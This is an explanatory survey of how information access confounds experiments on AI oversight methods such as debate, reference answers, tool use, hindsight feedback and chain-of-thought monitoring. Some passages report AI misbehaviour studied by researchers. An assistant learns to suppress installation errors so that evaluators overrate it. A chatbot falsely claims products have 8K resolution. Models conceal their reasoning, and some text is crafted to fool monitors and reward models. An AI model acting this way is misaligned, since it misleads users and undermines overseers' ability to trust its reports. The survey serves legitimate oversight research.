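Carro and colleagues deal with prior knowledge by asking the same judges for an answer before and after the debate. This avoids the need for a separate baseline group, but people and models may change their answers just because someone asks again. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) measured this effect in panels of AI judges that discuss a verdict. After one round of discussion, far more panels were unanimous. Asking the judges to reconsider without seeing anyone else's answer produced 79.6% of that increase, and showing them the other judges' verdicts without any arguments produced 91.5%, so the arguments accounted for only a small remainder.

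A before-and-after comparison therefore needs a group that answers twice without the debate. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, human judges went from 41.3% to 57.6% correct after a debate, while judges who heard a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The consultancy group also answered twice and didn't improve, so answering twice is less likely to explain the gain after debate. This control is imperfect because a misleading consultant could have cancelled out an improvement from rethinking.

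The most informative option is a *crossed design*, which runs every method at every level of information access. Two methods and two levels require four arms. This design requires the most resources, particularly with human judges, because someone who has read a story can't go back to judging without it. Khan and colleagues never reused a story with their human judges. This restriction and other filtering left them with 200 usable questions. A crossed design is impossible if the experimenter can't give the evaluator the source, because two of the four arms require it. The experimenter may then have to use smaller tasks, with sources short enough to read, and argue separately that the results apply to larger ones.

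AI judges remove much of the extra work of crossing two factors. Elasky and colleagues crossed method with the judge's ability (not with its information) by keeping every transcript and rerunning only the final judgement with a stronger model. Debate beat consultancy by 0.140 in macro-F1 with the original judge and by 0.033 with the stronger one. Debate's own score hardly changed, from 0.833 to 0.837, while consultancy's rose from 0.692 to 0.805. If they had tested only the stronger judge, debate would have looked like a minor improvement.

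An experimenter could reuse transcripts in the same way to vary method and information independently, by showing the old debates to a judge who has the story. This would test how the judge uses a debate, but the experimenter would need new debates to learn how debaters behave when they know the judge can look things up.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Judges answer two-option questions about a long report, either directly or after a debate between two models that have read it. Half of the judges in each arm can read the report themselves.

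| | Judge without the report | Judge with the report | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judgement | 55% | 90% | +35 |
| Debate | 75% | 88% | +13 |
| Gain from debate | +20 | −2 | −22 |

When evaluators can't read the report, debate raises their accuracy by $75 - 55 = 20$ percentage points. This measures the effect of debate as a whole, which is the relevant comparison for people whose evaluators would otherwise answer unaided. It doesn't show that arguing itself helps, because the debates also gave evaluators passages from the report.

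When judges have the report, the gain from debate is $88 - 90 = -2$ points. This information-matched comparison gives no sign that debate improves the judgement of someone who has the source. Whether the drop is evidence of slight harm or is consistent with no effect depends on how many questions the experiment used. The result is also weak evidence about harder material, because these judges get 90% right by reading, so most of them don't have the difficulty that debate is supposed to solve. A better test would use a report that judges can read but often misunderstand.

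The *interaction* is the difference between the two gains, $-2 - 20 = -22$ points, so the effect of debate depends heavily on whether the judge has the report. The last column gives the same figure, since the report adds 35 points for a judge who answers directly and only 13 for one who also gets a debate. We would expect this if the debate and the report supply much of the same information.

Part of the interaction is unavoidable. A judge at 90% can gain at most 10 points, so any method that gained 20 points without the report would have an interaction of −10 or lower. But this limit can't explain why the gain disappeared altogether, since 10 points were still available. The interaction also doesn't separate the effect of the quotations from that of the arguments. A fifth arm, in which judges see only the quotations, would help separate them.

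Researchers often summarize such results as the *gap recovered*, the share of the distance between a floor and a ceiling that a method closes:

$$\frac{\text{method} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}} = \frac{75 - 55}{90 - 55} \approx 57\%$$

Here the floor is the accuracy of direct judgement without the report, and the ceiling is its accuracy with the report. Debate provides 57% of the accuracy improvement that reading the report would bring. This matters when evaluators can't be allowed to read the report; otherwise, letting them read it is 15 points better than debate. The 57% does not measure how much of the report's information debate conveys.

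Burns and colleagues defined the measure in 2023 for a different problem, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes this original version. In that version, the floor is the weak model's own performance, and the ceiling is the performance of a strong model trained on correct labels. Khan and colleagues applied the formula to debate, using judges without the story as the floor and judges with the story as the ceiling, and reported that debate recovers 60% of the gap.

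The percentage of a gap that a method recovers means little without the floor and ceiling. In the main test by Khan and colleagues, AI judges scored 48% without the story and the best judge scored 92.5% with it, a gap of more than 40 points. In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered about 45% of a much narrower gap. The floor was 72.6%, the best accuracy a model reached when a judge rated its solutions directly, and the ceiling was 77.3%, from training on the true answers. Debate reached 74.7%, a gain of about two points. Because the gap is so narrow, a ceiling one point higher would have reduced the percentage recovered to 37%.

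Many published experiments on hidden texts have only three of the four arms. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues never gave the article to judges who read a debate, and Khan and colleagues never gave the story to theirs. Three arms are enough to calculate the gain without the source and the gap recovered, but not the gain with the source or the interaction, the two numbers that bear on the mechanism question.

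### When information is part of the method

An advocate of debate could object to this matching because debate exists to bring out what the debaters know and the judge doesn't. Michael and colleagues treat debate as a way to extract knowledge from experts who may be unreliable, though they note that they haven't shown it extracts everything the experts know. Giving the judge the source removes the need for extraction, so the comparison would no longer test debate on the task it is meant for.

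The objection is correct about debate as a whole. If debate brings out useful facts that the evaluator would otherwise lack, those facts are a real benefit and should count in deciding whether to use it. But advocates also claim a specific mechanism, that an opponent makes false arguments easier to see through, and the benefit from the added facts is not evidence for it.

To support the package claim, an experimenter has to compare the complete method with a realistic rival, on the kind of task where people will use it, and account for the resources each requires. For a story the judge can't read, the rival might be a search tool with access to the same story. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment is a package comparison, and its main result is that debate kept the judge reliable for longer as training went on. They also report that debate needed more training steps, and that only half of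 each batch went towards improving the model's solutions. They say they don't know exactly why peak accuracy was higher, but a developer with a similar task could adopt the method without knowing.

The mechanism claim needs evidence from matched arms or from changing one ingredient at a time. Some preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues come close to this. When they used a fixed critic instead of one trained alongside the solver, the results were no better than with direct rating. The judge still had a critique to read, so a critique alone was not enough. They conclude that training the critic and solver together is essential.

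If the claim is that debate selects better passages, giving every judge the whole source would remove the effect. The experimenter should instead have debaters and a neutral search tool each pick passages from the same source, under the same length limit, and show judges only the passages, without any arguments. If the debaters' passages lead to more correct answers, competition between the debaters has improved the selection.

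## Changing the information while keeping the method fixed

In the invented example of the long report, debate raised the scores of judges who answered without the report by 20 points, and access to the report itself raised scores by 35. We need the second figure to interpret the first, because quotations in a debate also give judges material from the report. If material alone often moves judges by 20 points or more, the quotations could account for the whole gain from debate. Most of that gain would have to come from the arguing only if extra material usually moved a judge by just a point or two.

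Khan and colleagues measured how much access to a story helps by testing direct judgement with and without it, and found a gap of more than 40 points. Other researchers have varied access to reference answers, tools, information about later consequences, and the AI's reasoning.

### Reference answers

A reference answer is a solution that the evaluator can compare with the AI's work. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a reference answer helps a model judge. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. GPT-4 had written the benchmark's references, and the researchers corrected 15 that were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers. The researchers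 dropped the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

Five of the models then acted as judges. They either marked single answers as correct or incorrect, or picked the correct answer from a pair. Each judge did this with no reference, with a reference it had written itself, and with the human-written one. Krumdick and colleagues report agreement with the human markers as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. They also separate the questions that the judge had answered correctly itself from those it had got wrong. These are the results for GPT-4o:

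| Task | GPT-4o's own answer to the question | No reference | Self-written reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick from a pair | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Pick from a pair | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Mark one answer | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Mark one answer | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

When GPT-4o marked single answers, the human-written reference added 0.13 on questions GPT-4o could answer and 0.65 on questions it couldn't. A judge that can answer the question already has a reference, in effect. The value of information therefore depends heavily on what the evaluator knows, even when the task and instructions stay the same.

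The self-written reference is a useful control because it gives the judge more text and computation but no outside facts. When judges compared pairs of answers, it didn't help any of the five on questions they had got wrong. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 0.30 to 0.16, presumably because it was comparing both answers with its own mistake. So the gain from the human-written reference probably doesn't come from the extra text or computation.

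The design may exaggerate the gain, because the people who marked the answers also had the human-written references. Judges given those references therefore read the same document as the people whose marks they were compared with. A further test suggests that this matters little. Krumdick and colleagues gave the judges GPT-4o's answers as references, using only questions where people had confirmed that those answers were correct. The judges' agreement with the human marks was 0.61, compared with 0.69 with the human-written references and 0.46 with no reference.

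The same test shows that bad information can be worse than none. When the researchers edited the human-written references to make them wrong, agreement fell to 0.21, and judges often rejected correct answers. A reference taken at random from another question did no harm overall, with agreement of 0.50. The judges could apparently ignore a plainly irrelevant reference, but not a wrong one that looked relevant.

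### Web search and code execution

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave fact-checking and code tools to model evaluators that had to pick the better of two responses. In the version with tools, a model first decides which tools suit the responses. The fact-checking tool splits a response into separate claims and searches the web for each, and the code interpreter runs programs or checks calculations. A model then reads the findings and makes the choice. If no tool seems useful, the system returns the original evaluator's choice.

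Tools helped most with long factual answers and difficult programming problems. Each figure is the percentage of pairs on which the evaluator chose the better response, so guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Original evaluator | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, short prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | GPT-3.5 Turbo, short prompt | 31% | 71% |
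| Competition programming | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |

The first two rows show how much a measured gain depends on the baseline. The system with tools is nearly the same in both rows because it fell back on the original evaluator in at most 2.2% of cases on these tasks. Its advantage is 18 points over an evaluator with a short prompt but only 2 points over one with a detailed prompt, which has the model write its own answer before comparing the two responses. The detailed prompt raised accuracy by 15 points without supplying any outside facts.

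The programming gains are larger, but the way the researchers built the dataset probably inflates them. In each of the 310 pairs, the correct program was an existing solution and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect one. Evaluators without tools did worse than chance, which Findeis and colleagues think may reflect a preference for text that resembles a model's own. Running the code revealed faults and also corrected this preference. If both programs had come from the same source, the evaluators would probably have started closer to 50% and had less room to improve.

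Tools didn't help on every task. On 116 hard versions of grade-school maths problems, the evaluator with the detailed prompt and no tools beat every version with tools, but evaluators with tools beat it on another maths dataset. On simple coding tasks, where GPT-4-class evaluators already scored above 97%, tools reduced accuracy by up to 9%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that running the code may have added noise. On general chat and safety questions, which the tools weren't meant for, the loss was under 2%.

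In these experiments, the version with tools also makes more model calls and uses different prompts, so its gains reflect the whole system, not just the added information. A web search can give the evaluator a fact it never had, but running a program mainly saves the evaluator computation, since an ideal reader could have worked out the result from the code.

### Consequences the evaluator can't see

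Evaluators usually rate an AI's work before its consequences are known. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens in training when evaluators see only part of what the AI did. In its simplest example, an AI assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package whose installation may fail. The evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can try to install CUDA normally, try with a command that suppresses error messages, or skip CUDA. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant may have skipped it or hidden a failure.

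Some invented scores show how this goes wrong. Suppose a successful installation is worth 4, skipping CUDA is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −3 because the user will discover it later. If half of all attempts succeed, the true average values are

$$\text{normal: } \tfrac12(4) + \tfrac12(-2) = 1 \qquad \text{hiding errors: } \tfrac12(4) + \tfrac12(-3) = 0.5$$

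The assistant should therefore leave errors visible. But when the log is silent, the evaluator has to guess. If $h$ is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure, a silent log seems to be worth $-3h$, and the policy of hiding errors seems to be worth

$$\tfrac12(4) + \tfrac12(-3h) = 2 - 1.5h$$

This is more than 1 when $h$ is below two-thirds. An evaluator who considers the two explanations equally likely would value hiding errors at 1.25, and training on those ratings would teach the assistant to hide them. With the same rating method, an evaluator who could see the hidden errors would value hiding them at 0.5, and training would teach the assistant to leave them visible.

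Lang and colleagues call this failure *deceptive inflation*, because the AI looks better by making the evaluator overestimate it. The opposite failure is *overjustification*. If the evaluator is too suspicious of silence, the AI may learn to produce long, unwanted logs to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues prove that when the log depends only on what happened, a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't truly best must show at least one of these failures relative to a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

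Changing the learning algorithm can also help, without giving the evaluator more information. Lang and colleagues tested one that accounts for what the evaluator saw and believed. It found the best policy in three of four small simulations in which standard training had failed, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. The algorithm needs the evaluator's beliefs as an input, and these would be hard to specify outside a simulation.

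*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of later information in a shopping-advice task. A chatbot that can see the features of three products advises a customer who can't see them and has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The researchers trained one chatbot on feedback given straight after the conversation, and another on *hindsight feedback*, given after the evaluator had learned whether the purchase met the requirement. During training, a language model played the customer and simulated the outcomes.

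The researchers then recruited 200 people online to use the chatbots in ten shopping scenarios and randomly assigned each person to one chatbot. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirement, and then rated the service again.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
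| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 is the effect of information on the evaluator, since the same people rated the same advice both times. Being asked twice is unlikely to explain the fall, because users of the other chatbot also rated twice and their average barely moved. The differences in utility and regret show how training on better-informed feedback affected the AI. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely said that two products had 8K resolution, while the other truthfully said that none did. Comparing the two chatbots only by immediate ratings would have shown almost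 no difference.

### When knowing the outcome misleads

Learning the outcome can also make an evaluator's judgement worse. In a 1988 experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 20 people to rate the quality of decisions, most of them medical. In one case, a physician decides to operate on a man's heart although 8% of patients die from the operation. Participants showed *outcome bias*, rating decisions more favourably when the outcome was good than when it was bad, even though the decision maker had known the same facts in both cases.

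Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment in a preregistered online study of 692 people. The original participants had each seen both good and bad outcomes, but Aiyer and colleagues compared separate groups so that participants couldn't try to make their ratings of the two versions consistent. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, records the replication as successful, with the bias in the same direction as in the original.

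This is consistent with the finding about shopping advice. The chatbot could see whether a television had 8K resolution, so what the customer later discovered is evidence about whether the advice was honest. But the physician couldn't have known whether this patient would be among the 8%, so the death was bad luck and is only weak evidence about the decision. An experimenter who plans to show evaluators the consequences should first check whether the AI could have foreseen them.

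Luck is less of a problem when outcomes are used as rewards over many training attempts, because good decisions still receive higher rewards on average. An evaluator grading a single decision can't average out luck in this way.

### The AI's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they act or answer. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much this text helps a *monitor*, an evaluator that tries to detect a property of the AI's behaviour, such as cheating. The monitor, usually the model GPT-5 Thinking, saw only the AI's actions and final answer, only its reasoning, or everything. Their suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In one of them, the AI gets a coding task that it cannot complete honestly, so if its program passes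 the tests, it must have cheated.

The researchers score a monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it catches by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25. Plain accuracy would be misleading because a monitor that never raised an alarm would score very high if the AI rarely cheated.

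Monitors that read only the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. Blackwell's theory doesn't predict the first result, because neither the reasoning nor the actions contain all the information in the other. An ideal monitor would never do worse by seeing both, but real monitors sometimes do. In OpenAI's own training runs, Guan and colleagues found a few cases in which the monitor was fooled by text in the AI's final response that seemed designed to fool a reward model.

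Monitors' scores also rose faster with more computation when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only actions and answers. A comparison that gives every evaluator the same amount of computation could therefore still favour the method whose evaluator has better information.

A monitor may also do well because the task itself suggests what the AI will do. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) therefore compares a monitor that reads the reasoning with one that sees only the prompt given to the AI. It also separates ideal monitors from practical ones, so researchers can tell whether a poor score comes from uninformative reasoning or from a weak monitor. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish reasoning that lacks the relevant information from reasoning that contains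 it in a form the monitor can't understand.

The same type of access can therefore be much less useful with a different AI. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) studied looped models, which pass each token through the same layers several times and so can do more computation without writing it down. The researchers included the correct answer in a question as the user's guess, told the model to conceal what had driven its answer, and scored how well a monitor could detect from the reasoning that the model had relied on the guess. When they increased the number of passes from four to eight, the score for one small model fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. Other tasks showed weaker or different trends, and looped models were not less monitorable overall than ordinary models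 of similar size or depth.

Wang and colleagues also cite OpenAI's report that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, is substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessors. The large advantage that Guan and colleagues measured in 2025 may therefore be smaller for newer models.

### Interpreting comparisons that leave access uncontrolled

These effects are large compared with many differences between methods, such as the gain of about two points from debate in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiment. Tools changed an evaluator's accuracy by amounts ranging from a 9% loss to a 40-point gain. If two methods differ in their access to a reference answer or a search tool, that difference alone could create the measured advantage, hide a real one, or reverse the methods' ranking.

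A reader can't correct for this by subtracting a standard amount. The same human-written reference helped GPT-4o five times as much on questions it couldn't answer as on questions it could. The experimenter has to measure the value of the information with the same evaluators and tasks as in the main comparison. Even then, subtracting that value can mislead, because a debate or critique may already supply some of the same information, as in the invented example.

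When access isn't controlled, evaluators with more information don't always have the advantage. Suppose a method whose evaluators have a search tool ties with one whose evaluators have none. The tool may have made up for a weaker procedure in the first method, or misleading search results may have held back a better one. Running the first method again without the tool would distinguish these explanations.

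An uncontrolled comparison is easiest to interpret when the less-informed evaluators do better. If judges who read only a debate outperform judges who read the whole source, a lack of information can't explain why the source readers did worse. The experimenter still has to test some of the source readers without the source, to check that reading it didn't make their judgments worse.

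## Comparing debate with direct judgement

Most experiments that compare debate with direct judgement use questions about short stories. The debaters read the story, and the judge either never sees it or has only a few minutes to look through it. In one experiment where judges couldn't see the story, debate raised their accuracy by 28 percentage points. In two others, where judges could look through the story and read the debaters' quotations, adding the debaters' arguments did not improve accuracy.

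### The hidden-text design

The stories and questions come from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with four-option questions. People who had read a whole text wrote questions about it, and others answered them with either unlimited time or 45 seconds to look at the text. Khan and colleagues kept the questions that everyone with unlimited time answered correctly but fewer than half of the readers with 45 seconds did. The judge chose between the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers had rated the best distractor.

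Each debater receives the story, the question and one of the two answers to defend. In each of three rounds, both debaters write at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds, and they put tags around anything they quote. A program checks whether the quoted words appear in the story in exactly that order, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labels each quotation as verified or unverified, and the researchers tell the judge to trust only the verified ones. The judge then picks an answer from the transcript without seeing the story.

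Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, because a debater could otherwise invent a story in which the wrong answer is right.

The floor is direct judgement without the story, and the ceiling is direct judgement with it. The floor can differ from 50% if the wording reveals the answer or the judge already knows the story. Khan and colleagues call the judges in these two conditions "naive" and "expert". Kenton and colleagues call the conditions question answering without the article and with the article in their 2024 experiments.

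*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) still uses this design, on the grounds that a judge who can't see the text has to decide solely on the quality of the arguments. That isn't quite right when debaters can also win by finding better quotations.

### Quotations with and without the arguments

The first debate experiments on these stories limited the judge's reading time instead of hiding the text. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 freelance writers to read stories of about 5,000 words and argue for an assigned answer in up to 500 characters. The writers backed each argument with one to three short quotations and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

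The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds for each question. They always had the full story on screen, either alone, with both writers' quotations, or with the quotations and the arguments. Workers rotated through these three conditions but never judged the same question twice.

The researchers report accuracy separately for three groups of questions, according to how they had picked the wrong answer:

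| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Readers with unlimited time | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Quotations alone (middle column) raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points. Parrish and colleagues conclude that the arguments had no clear effect. Without the quotations-only condition, the experiment would have shown a gain of 1 to 5 points in every row, and most readers would have mistakenly credited the arguments.

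This control is useful because the judges in the middle column saw the same quotations as the judges who also saw the arguments, so any difference between the two groups must come from the arguments or from chance. A control group given randomly chosen passages, or the story alone, could not separate the effect of the debaters' arguments from the effect of their choice of quotations.

Since every judge could open the story, the quotations added no new material. They saved judges from searching 5,000 words under time pressure, and clicking on a quotation showed where it appeared in the story. The median judge answered in 54 seconds with the quotations and 69 seconds without them. The number of quotations also seems to have influenced judges. When no arguments were shown, each extra quotation supporting an answer raised the share of judges who chose it by 2.8 percentage points.

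The control removes the arguments but keeps the quotations, which the writers picked while competing for bonuses. The experiment therefore can't show whether a neutral search tool would have picked better or worse quotations.

A pilot with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds makes it less likely that judges had too little time to read the arguments. The limit hardly affected accuracy, and extra time helped most when judges had only the story. A more serious limitation is that the two writers worked independently, so neither could point out a flaw in the other's case, and the theory of debate depends on such rebuttal.

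In a follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to attack the existing arguments and gave judges five minutes per decision. The 16 judges were the better-performing half of a pilot group. They could abstain, and the first payment scheme made abstaining worthwhile if they were less than 60% sure. Every judge had the story and the quotations.

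| Stage | Result | Without arguments | With arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first arguments | Correct | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| After the first arguments | Wrong | 17.1% | 20.4% |
| After the counter-arguments | Correct | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| After the counter-arguments | Wrong | 17.5% | 20.7% |

None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the share of wrong answers was almost the same in both groups, at about 13% to 14%.

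Poor writing probably doesn't explain the result. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments for quality, and all four types averaged above 7 out of 10. Between 85% and 90% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack. But 16 judges are too few to rule out a small benefit. Parrish and colleagues also point out that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, don't have one clearly right answer.

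### Hiding the story completely

In later studies, the judge could not read the story. According to Kenton and colleagues, Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that this kind of debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues then got it to work with AI debaters, using GPT-4-Turbo and a second model call that picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each speech. They tested AI judges and 21 human judges, and the main human test used 47 questions.

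| Judge | Floor | Debate | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 76% | 92.5% | 63% |
| Human | 60% | 88% | 89% | 97% |
| Human, if the true ceiling is 100% | 60% | 88% | 100% | 70% |

The AI judge's 63% is close to the 60% that Khan and colleagues report for a larger set of 400 questions.

The 97% for human judges is much less reliable, because Khan and colleagues did not measure a human ceiling. They used 89%, the accuracy of the people who originally tested QuALITY's harder questions with access to the text. The debate judges had an easier task, choosing between two answers instead of four. Khan and colleagues had also dropped every question that any reader with unlimited time got wrong. They therefore treat 89% as a lower bound. If the ceiling were 100%, debate would recover 70% of the gap.

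The human floor is also approximate, because the researchers measured it on 24 different questions. But both kinds of judge gained 28 points, far more than such details could explain, so debate clearly helps a judge who would otherwise have to guess.

To find the source of the gain, Khan and colleagues ran versions of the debate in which the models could only quote or only argue. AI judges were most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments therefore lowered accuracy here too, even though the debaters were now AI models and the judge had no story to check. Khan and colleagues think that letting debaters use their own words helps the one with the wrong answer. They kept arguments in their main experiment because that seemed more natural for human readers and closer to how people use language models.

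Human judges seem to have relied on the quotations as well. Of the 16 who answered a survey, 81% said they mostly used quotations to decide. When judges got a debate wrong, the researchers read the transcript to find out why, and in 67% of these cases the debater with the correct answer had chosen its evidence badly. In 26%, that debater had failed to respond properly to its opponent. (An error could have more than one cause.)

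Khan and colleagues tested debates of up to six rounds and found that AI judges did best after one or two. Seeing more of the text doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate either. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debates of one and two turns and finds judges equally accurate after both, although the shorter debates showed them less material. One well-chosen passage may be enough for many of these questions.

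None of these experiments fully isolates the effect of the quotations on a judge who can't see the story. Parrish and colleagues showed judges exactly the debaters' quotations, but those judges could also search the text. Khan and colleagues hid the text, but their quotation-only debaters followed different rules and may have picked different passages than they would have to support an argument. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues showed a judge only the quotations from finished debates. With AI judges, this test would require only one more judgement per transcript, and it would show how much of the 28-point gain the quotations can produce without the arguments.

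### Tasks with nothing hidden

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Three tasks had an article that only the debaters could read: QuALITY stories, short Wikipedia articles, and experts' explanations of the answers to very difficult science questions. Five had no article, so the judge had the same information as the debaters. These covered college subjects, grade-school maths, logic puzzles, questions that tend to prompt common falsehoods, and the same science questions without the explanations. The ninth used questions with images, which both the judge and the debaters could see.

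Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and four models took turns as judge. The table shows how each judge did with debate compared with direct judgement:

| Judge | Article hidden: debate against no article | Article hidden: debate against reading the article | No article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Worse | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | Worse | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
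| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse | Worse |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only judge that could read images, and debate and direct judgement didn't differ significantly on the image questions either (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues think that the results from two of the judges provide little evidence about oversight when nothing is hidden from the judge. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it was no weaker than the debaters. They conclude from the results for the other two judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, that debate has a small benefit or none.

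The reasons for setting the other two aside are sensible, but the case for even a small benefit then rests mainly on one p-value of 0.037. With four judges, at least one p-value that low would occur by chance fairly often. A standard correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125.

Debater quality also mattered more when the debaters had an article to quote. Kenton and colleagues ranked five debaters by how often they persuaded the judge. When the article was hidden from the judge, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgements, but with no article, accuracy barely changed. The researchers suggest that judges depend more on the debaters when they can't get the information any other way.

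### Using information directly

Kenton and colleagues conclude that information is "best used directly", which is good advice for tasks like theirs, but it would be wrong to extend it to every kind of source. The QuALITY stories are about 5,000 tokens long, the Wikipedia articles are shorter, and the experts' explanations nearly state the answer. The experiment shows that these judges, including the weakest, could read well enough to benefit from such sources, but it can't show how judges would do with a million pages of company records or an article they could read but not understand.

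Kenton and colleagues also never gave a judge both the article and a debate. Parrish and colleagues came closest to doing so, and they found no benefit from the arguments for people who had limited time with the story.

### Why the researchers remained hopeful

Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that strong evidence for debate would have been a clear win over direct judgement, which they hadn't found. One of their two reasons for remaining optimistic was that they had only prompted existing models to debate, whereas the theory is about debaters that have learned from winning and losing. That was a fair point, and an experiment without training couldn't settle it.

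The other reason was that their judges had probably been trained much more on answering questions than on judging debates. Users mostly ask models questions, and developers often choose training methods by how well the resulting models do on question-answering benchmarks. A judge trained to assess debates might therefore do better.

Some of their transcripts support this. They examined 12 logic puzzles on which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong side. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. Both debaters were also Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the model could find a flaw when debating and then fail to act on it when judging.

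Attempts to prepare judges better have had mixed results. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from debates between people, labelled with the correct answers, and its judgements improved. Showing GPT-4-Turbo a few worked examples raised its accuracy by about 6 points. But Kenton and colleagues gave their judges six examples and found no significant improvement. Asking the judges to reason in writing before deciding either made no difference or made their judgements worse.

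Lack of practice at judging debates also can't easily explain the results from Parrish and colleagues, whose judges were people. If researchers do train a judge on debates, they should give the direct judge the same amount of training on the same questions. Otherwise, a gain from the training might look like an effect of debate.

Another limitation may have made debate look better than it is. Developers train chat models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues found that debaters assigned the wrong answer often conceded, particularly on general-knowledge and maths questions. When a debater concedes, the judge can easily choose the right answer without any skill at judging arguments. An AI that was trying to deceive the judge would not concede so readily.

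### Gaps in reading and gaps in ability

Hiding the story from the judge is a convenient way to imitate a gap in expertise, because the experimenter knows exactly what the judge lacks, can use the best available model as the judge, and can still score every answer.

Khan and colleagues also preferred hidden text because debate hadn't worked in the other settings they tried. They had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten datasets with nothing hidden, and debate beat the best non-debate method on only one. When a weaker model, Claude 2, judged debates between copies of GPT-4, it did no better than when it answered directly. The researchers recommend hidden text as the setting in which debate had a measurable effect, so the 28-point gain may not be typical.

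A judge who hasn't read a story can usually understand a sentence quoted from it straight away. But when a judge has a whole proof and can't follow it, quoting one of its lines again doesn't explain why that line is wrong.

Verification doesn't transfer well either. A simple program can confirm that a sentence appears in a story, which settles much of what the judge needs to know. Confirming that a line appears in a proof is less useful, because the judge needs to know whether the step is valid. Kenton and colleagues doubt that anything like the quotation checker will be available for the problems they care about most. Khan and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect debates in other fields to use other evidence, such as simulations or experimental data.

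Hidden-text experiments are still relevant to some real problems. A lawyer may have to rely on an AI that has read far more documents than any person could. The lawyer would understand the important ones if someone pointed them out, so they mostly need help finding passages. But the experiments are a poor guide to whether debate would help someone check research that is beyond their understanding.

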